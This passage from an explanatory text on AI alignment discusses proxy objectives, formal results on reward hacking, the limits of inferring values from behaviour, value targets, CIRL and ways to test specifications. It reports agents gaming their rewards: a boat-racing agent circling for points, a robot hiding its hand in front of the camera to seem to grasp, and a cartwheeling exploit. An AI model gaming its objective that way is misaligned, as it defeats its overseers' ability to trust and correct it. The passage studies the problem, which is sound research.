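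If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could still reduce that attribute a little further to increase one that the proxy includes. This alone need not be a disaster, since that level may be tolerable.

The main theorem is about when it is a disaster. Choose any level of true value, however low. The machine will eventually push the true value down to that level or below, whichever attributes the proxy mentions, under two conditions:

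- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The first condition typically holds when each attribute becomes less valuable, or more expensive to increase, as it grows. In the hospital example, the logarithms make each attribute less valuable as it grows. If the true value were x + y, the condition would fail, and spending the whole budget on surgery would lose nothing. The floor on cleaning works by making the second condition false.

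Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that ranks online posts. The true value is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16, and the proxy rewards only revenue and engagement. If the system shifts resources evenly, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls. If no attribute can drop below zero, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1, below the starting total. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and in each case the true value ended below where it began. The loss in this example is limited because the attributes cannot become arbitrarily bad.

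The theorem is about a machine that maximises its proxy without stopping, but many specifications that verifiers check are thresholds. Requiring x to be at least 1.5 does not push the system to take everything from cleaning, but it doesn't prevent that either.

One fix is to require the machine to leave unchanged every attribute the proxy omits. Then, if the proxy values the other attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is a gain in true value. This is difficult because the machine must avoid changing things that nobody has listed. Like the proxy, Nayebi's low-impact objective, U₄, covers only a chosen set of measures.

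Another repair is for a person to check the world at regular intervals and then replace the proxy or switch the machine off. In the worst case this gains nothing, because between checks the machine could destroy a great deal of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. Only switching it off immediately is guaranteed to do no harm. The result improves if the machine never wastes resources and changes the world only a little between checks. The person can then reward whatever is most worth increasing at that moment. In the hospital, when x is 0.5 and y is 1.5, a little more surgery is worth three times as much as the same amount of cleaning. The person would reward surgery until the shares were equal and then stop.

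This is easier for the person than writing down all human values, since they only have to judge what matters most in the present situation. They still have to notice that training is being cut before the damage is serious. The machine also must not interfere with their ability to change its proxy, which is one reason people want corrigible agents.

### Rewards that are safe to maximise

Some proxies might be harmless even though they are incomplete. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is possible. An agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and receives a numerical reward for what it does. A proxy reward is hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

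"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because it never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one, even though it overlooks the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

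A proxy that ignores differences in value can likewise be safe or unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though they are worth only 2.5.

The safe proxies stop being safe once the robot can act at random. For example, one policy might clean only the attic, half of the time, while another cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen always. The proxy for attic and bedroom ranks the first policy higher, at 0.5 to 0.4, but the first policy's true reward is lower, at 0.5 to 1.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any random policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good.

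The proof is short if a policy can begin with a single random choice. Suppose the true reward and the proxy never rank two policies in opposite orders, and neither treats all policies as equal. Then one policy is best under both rewards, and another is worst under both. Following the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise gives a mixture for every level of reward in between. Suppose a policy π is as good as the mixture with λ = 0.6 under the true reward, but only as good as the mixture with λ = 0.4 under the proxy. The mixture with λ = 0.5 is then worse than π under the true reward and better than π under the proxy, which contradicts the first assumption. The same contradiction arises whenever the two values of λ differ, so they must be equal for every π, and both rewards rank all policies identically.

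The result still holds among policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy, and among policies that are nearly deterministic. But if the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

Skalse and colleagues infer that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable when treated as a proxy for broad human values. They also caution against overinterpreting this result, because their definition counts a proxy as hackable even if its only flaw is undervaluing some wonderful behaviour. A dishwashing reward might undervalue solving climate change, for example, but a robot that learns to wash dishes is very unlikely to stumble on a solution. The definition also doesn't account for how large the loss is or how likely the agent is to find the harmful policy.

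*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition of reward hacking. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs if maximising the proxy makes the true reward lower than under the base policy. Guarantees are easier to prove under this definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that a reward function corrected with feedback is not hackable in this sense. But doing no worse than the base policy is a low standard if the base policy is poor.

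A proxy that correlates well with the true reward can still fail badly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a world with a final goal worth a large reward M and an intermediate state that helps the agent reach it. After reaching the goal, the agent spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy matches the true reward, except that it also gives M/20 for each step in the intermediate state. If returning takes 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal earns roughly M/1,000 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns M/20 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there and never reaches the goal. Rewarding a company for having money, and not only for what it does with the money, is the same kind of mistake.

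Some preferences cannot be expressed by a standard reward function. Skalse and colleagues examined a world with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. There are 24 ways to rank these policies, but standard reward functions can produce only 12 of them.

### Reading values from behaviour

If people can't write their values down, a machine might use inverse reinforcement learning, which aims to infer a person's reward function from observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot determine that function, even if the machine can already predict everything the person will do.

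They separate a person's reward function R from the planner p, the process, including any biases, that turns what the person wants into actions. The machine observes only the policy π = p(R). Suppose someone drinks tea every morning and never coffee. This person may prefer tea and choose what they prefer, or prefer coffee and always choose what they like least. Both explanations predict the same behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so the behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

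Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward, as in the coffee story, adds only a few instructions to that program, so the true explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.

Some absurd explanations are simpler still. One is that the person values nothing and just happens to behave as they do. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and this one contains almost nothing else, so it is close to the shortest possible. A realistic explanation also has to include each bias and its strength. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed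 stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such details make the realistic explanation longer than the absurd ones, but they present this as a conjecture. All of these results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short.

People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. They hope that a machine given a few of these assumptions could infer the rest from data.

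Developers could have a system learn human values from people's choices instead of specifying those values themselves. This is a good reply, but any proof would then depend on an assumption about how choices reflect values. A common assumption is that people choose what they want, apart from random slips. A machine that assumed this about someone who had tried for ten years to stop smoking would count each cigarette as further evidence that they want to smoke, so more data would make it more confident in that conclusion. Whichever assumption developers chose would join the trusted base, the set of things the proof takes for granted. Observation could not confirm the assumption, because the same behavior would fit other assumptions equally well.

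### Instructions, interests or values

Even a perfect method for learning what people want would leave open which kind of "want" φ should express. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets:

| Target | The system does what… | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the person tells it to do | King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and starved |
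| Expressed intentions | the person means | the person may be mistaken or mean harm |
| Revealed preferences | the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | people have addictions, and some enjoy hurting others |
| Informed preferences | the person would want if rational and informed | a well-informed person can still want to hurt others |
| Interests | is good for the person | stealing may be good for the thief |
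| Values | it morally ought to do, according to the person or society | people disagree about morality |

These targets lead to different specifications, and a system can meet one while violating another. An agent trained to get a high score in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points. A proof that it maximised the score would have been correct, even though the agent never finished the race.

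*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, despite the abundance of data about them, since a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or approving of it later. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may reconcile themselves to having little. A system that met their preferences would help to keep things that way. Data about behaviour is also scarcest for emergencies, when the choice may matter most.

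Gabriel favours principles that combine several targets, such as letting people direct a system as they wish unless this would harm someone else. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to apply. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use in making choices, excluding those that are only a means to something else. Researchers could then ask people about choices they made based on their values. This would make it easier to judge whether a model's answer follows a value, but a verifier would still need an exact rule that covers answers nobody has seen.

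In general, specifications that are easier to write are further from what people ultimately care about. For example, it is much easier to define exactly whether a system obeyed a typed command than whether it treated someone justly.

Values also differ between people and change over time. Gabriel argues that even someone who had discovered the true morality would probably be unable to persuade everyone else by reason and evidence, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on them. A proof also concerns a fixed φ. If society's views change, φ no longer serves people's values, even though the theorem remains true. Großmann points out that AI systems may themselves cause such changes.

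### Forbidding a few things

Developers can avoid much of this by proving that a system never does certain things, such as draw more than 100 units of power, instead of trying to capture values. People then only have to agree that what φ forbids is bad, not that everything it allows is good. Gabriel notes that duties not to harm people have much wider support than duties to provide them with things such as food or education.

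The hospital example shows how valuable this can be. With the floor on cleaning, the reward for surgery is still hackable, because it ranks a split of 1.5 and 0.5 above equal shares. But the floor limits the damage to 0.29, and people who know the worst case may be able to tolerate a poor proxy.

A system can obey every prohibition by doing nothing, so prohibitions do not specify what it should achieve. They also cover only the hazards that developers list. Each prohibition must be narrow enough to define exactly. "Never open the safe" is narrow enough, but "never harm anyone" requires most of the definitions that developers were trying to avoid.

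Even an exact rule can be wrong in unusual cases. Suppose a hospital's security system comes with a proof that it never unlocks a certain ward at night. If a fire starts at night, the proof guarantees that the ward stays locked, so the patients can't get out. An exception for fires improves the rule, but somebody has to think of it first, and the specification φ then depends on a fire detector.

According to Gabriel, training methods that impose limits on an agent usually enforce them only approximately, and they require developers to specify the limits fully in advance. A proof would guarantee that the agent stays within the specified limits, but developers would still have to specify them fully in advance.

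### A system that is unsure of its objective

Another proposal is to have the system learn its objective instead of giving it a fixed one. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and a machine share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to learn about the reward from the person's behaviour while helping them.

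Uncertainty makes the machine more careful without anyone having to write a floor into the specification. Suppose the hospital's system believes that there is a 90% chance that only surgery matters and a 10% chance that surgery and cleaning matter equally. On average, the value of a division is then

ln x + 0.1 ln y,

which is highest when cleaning gets about 0.18. If cleaning does in fact matter, the true value is about −1.1. This is worse than equal shares but much better than what a system certain that only surgery matters would do. The system also has a reason to ask. Learning the answer before it acts would raise the expected value by about 0.2, so it would ask whenever a question cost less than that.

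The protection depends on how much probability the system assigns to the right possibility. If it assigns a 1% chance to cleaning mattering, cleaning gets only about 0.02 and the true value is −3.2. If that possibility isn't on the system's list, the loss again has no limit. Developers therefore no longer have to know how much each thing matters, but they still have to think of everything that might matter or find a way for the system to do so.

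Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here too, because the system can't learn from an answer without an assumption about how people's answers relate to their values. A manager under pressure to cut costs might say that cleaning is unimportant. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the order of questions can change what people say about their values. A system that misread such answers would become more certain and less careful.

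A proof could show that a system follows the mathematics of this proposal, or that it obeys a simpler rule, such as never cutting any budget item by more than half without approval. That rule is exact and covers training as well as cleaning, as long as training is a budget item, but it leaves the question of values to the person who approves the larger cuts.

### A fair procedure instead of a list of values

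People who disagree about the right outcome may still agree on how to decide. Gabriel thinks the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and he considers three ways to find them.

One is to look for principles that people already share, even if they hold them for different reasons. His main example is human rights, which people have defended within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. He also cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converge on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The reviewers also found that the documents differ considerably in how they interpret these principles, and that Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America have little part in the debate.

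This kind of agreement is hard to turn into φ. People can agree that an AI should be fair while some mean that its decisions should be free from bias and others mean that its benefits should reach everyone. Whoever writes φ has to choose between these meanings, and some people may then no longer agree.

Gabriel's next suggestion comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society or their own moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might want it to bring the greatest benefit to those who are worst off. The last principle, at least, can be stated mathematically. Under it, a policy that leaves two people with 5 each is better than one that leaves them with 9 and 1. But someone has to decide what the numbers measure, and nobody can put people in Rawls's imagined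 position to check what they would choose.

The remaining approach is to combine people's actual opinions, for example by voting. Suppose three people rank three rules for an AI:

- the first person prefers A to B and B to C;
- the second prefers B to C and C to A;
- the third prefers C to A and A to B.

When three people rank options A, B and C, two may prefer A to B, two B to C, and two C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The economist Kenneth Arrow and others have proved that every method of combining rankings breaks at least one of a few conditions that seem reasonable, so no method can be fair in every respect that people might want.

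Großmann objects that a fair process only moves the problem from finding the right values to defining the process. That is true, but defining a process can still be worthwhile. People who lose a vote often accept the result, even though they would never have accepted the winners' values. They can also repeat the process when opinions change, which a fixed list of values does not allow. Parts of the process also suit formal proof. One could prove that a system counts every vote once and acts only under rules that have passed. The proof would not establish whether the right people had a vote, or whether a majority should be allowed to decide the matter.

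### Testing the specification

None of these replies removes the need for the second premise, that meeting φ is enough to serve people's values. Developers can look for evidence against this premise by testing the specification before they prove anything about the system.

The easiest errors to find are vacuous specifications, which a useless system can satisfy. Earlier examples include the safety certificate that approves no states and the truthful assistant that sends no messages. If φ has the form "if P, then Q", developers can use a verifier to check whether P is ever true in the domain. If it never is, the proof will succeed for any system. Developers can also write a broken system, such as the sorter that writes only zeros, and check that φ rejects it.

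Errors are harder to find when a specification rejects some bad behaviour but allows other bad behaviour. To find them, developers can have a computer search for different ways to meet φ and show the results to people, whose judgement is most reliable on particular cases. In the hospital example, a search among the divisions that give surgery at least 1.5 would find some with almost no cleaning. An administrator would recognise the problem at once, even if they could not have written the correct formula.

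In a very small world, it is possible to check every pair of choices for cases where the proxy ranks them wrongly. The cleaning robot described by Skalse and colleagues can choose among eight sets of rooms, which make 28 pairs. The proxy that rewards only the attic ranks exactly one of those pairs in the wrong order. A few random comparisons would probably have missed it.

Some evidence suggests that such tests find real errors. Skalse and colleagues describe a study in which researchers built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and trained agents to maximise them. In five of the nine, the agents' behaviour got worse as measured by the true reward. Because the researchers were looking for this effect, five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary specifications fail. In another case, a robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so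 that it only appeared to grasp it. The people rating its behaviour approved of what they saw, and the error was found only because someone looked at what the robot had learned.

Verification can also reveal that a specification is too strict, as it did for property 2 of the ACAS Xu networks. But more proofs of the same kind do not find every error. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in verified distributed systems, and some of these were in the specifications the developers had used for their proofs.

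Testing a specification can also miss errors, particularly those that only a more capable system would exploit. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot that had been a standard test for years, until one trained with a better method scored far higher by turning cartwheels, which broke the simulator. They also describe cases in which the true reward rose along with the proxy for much of training, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Developers who tested those specifications with a weaker agent, or stopped training earlier, would have found nothing wrong.
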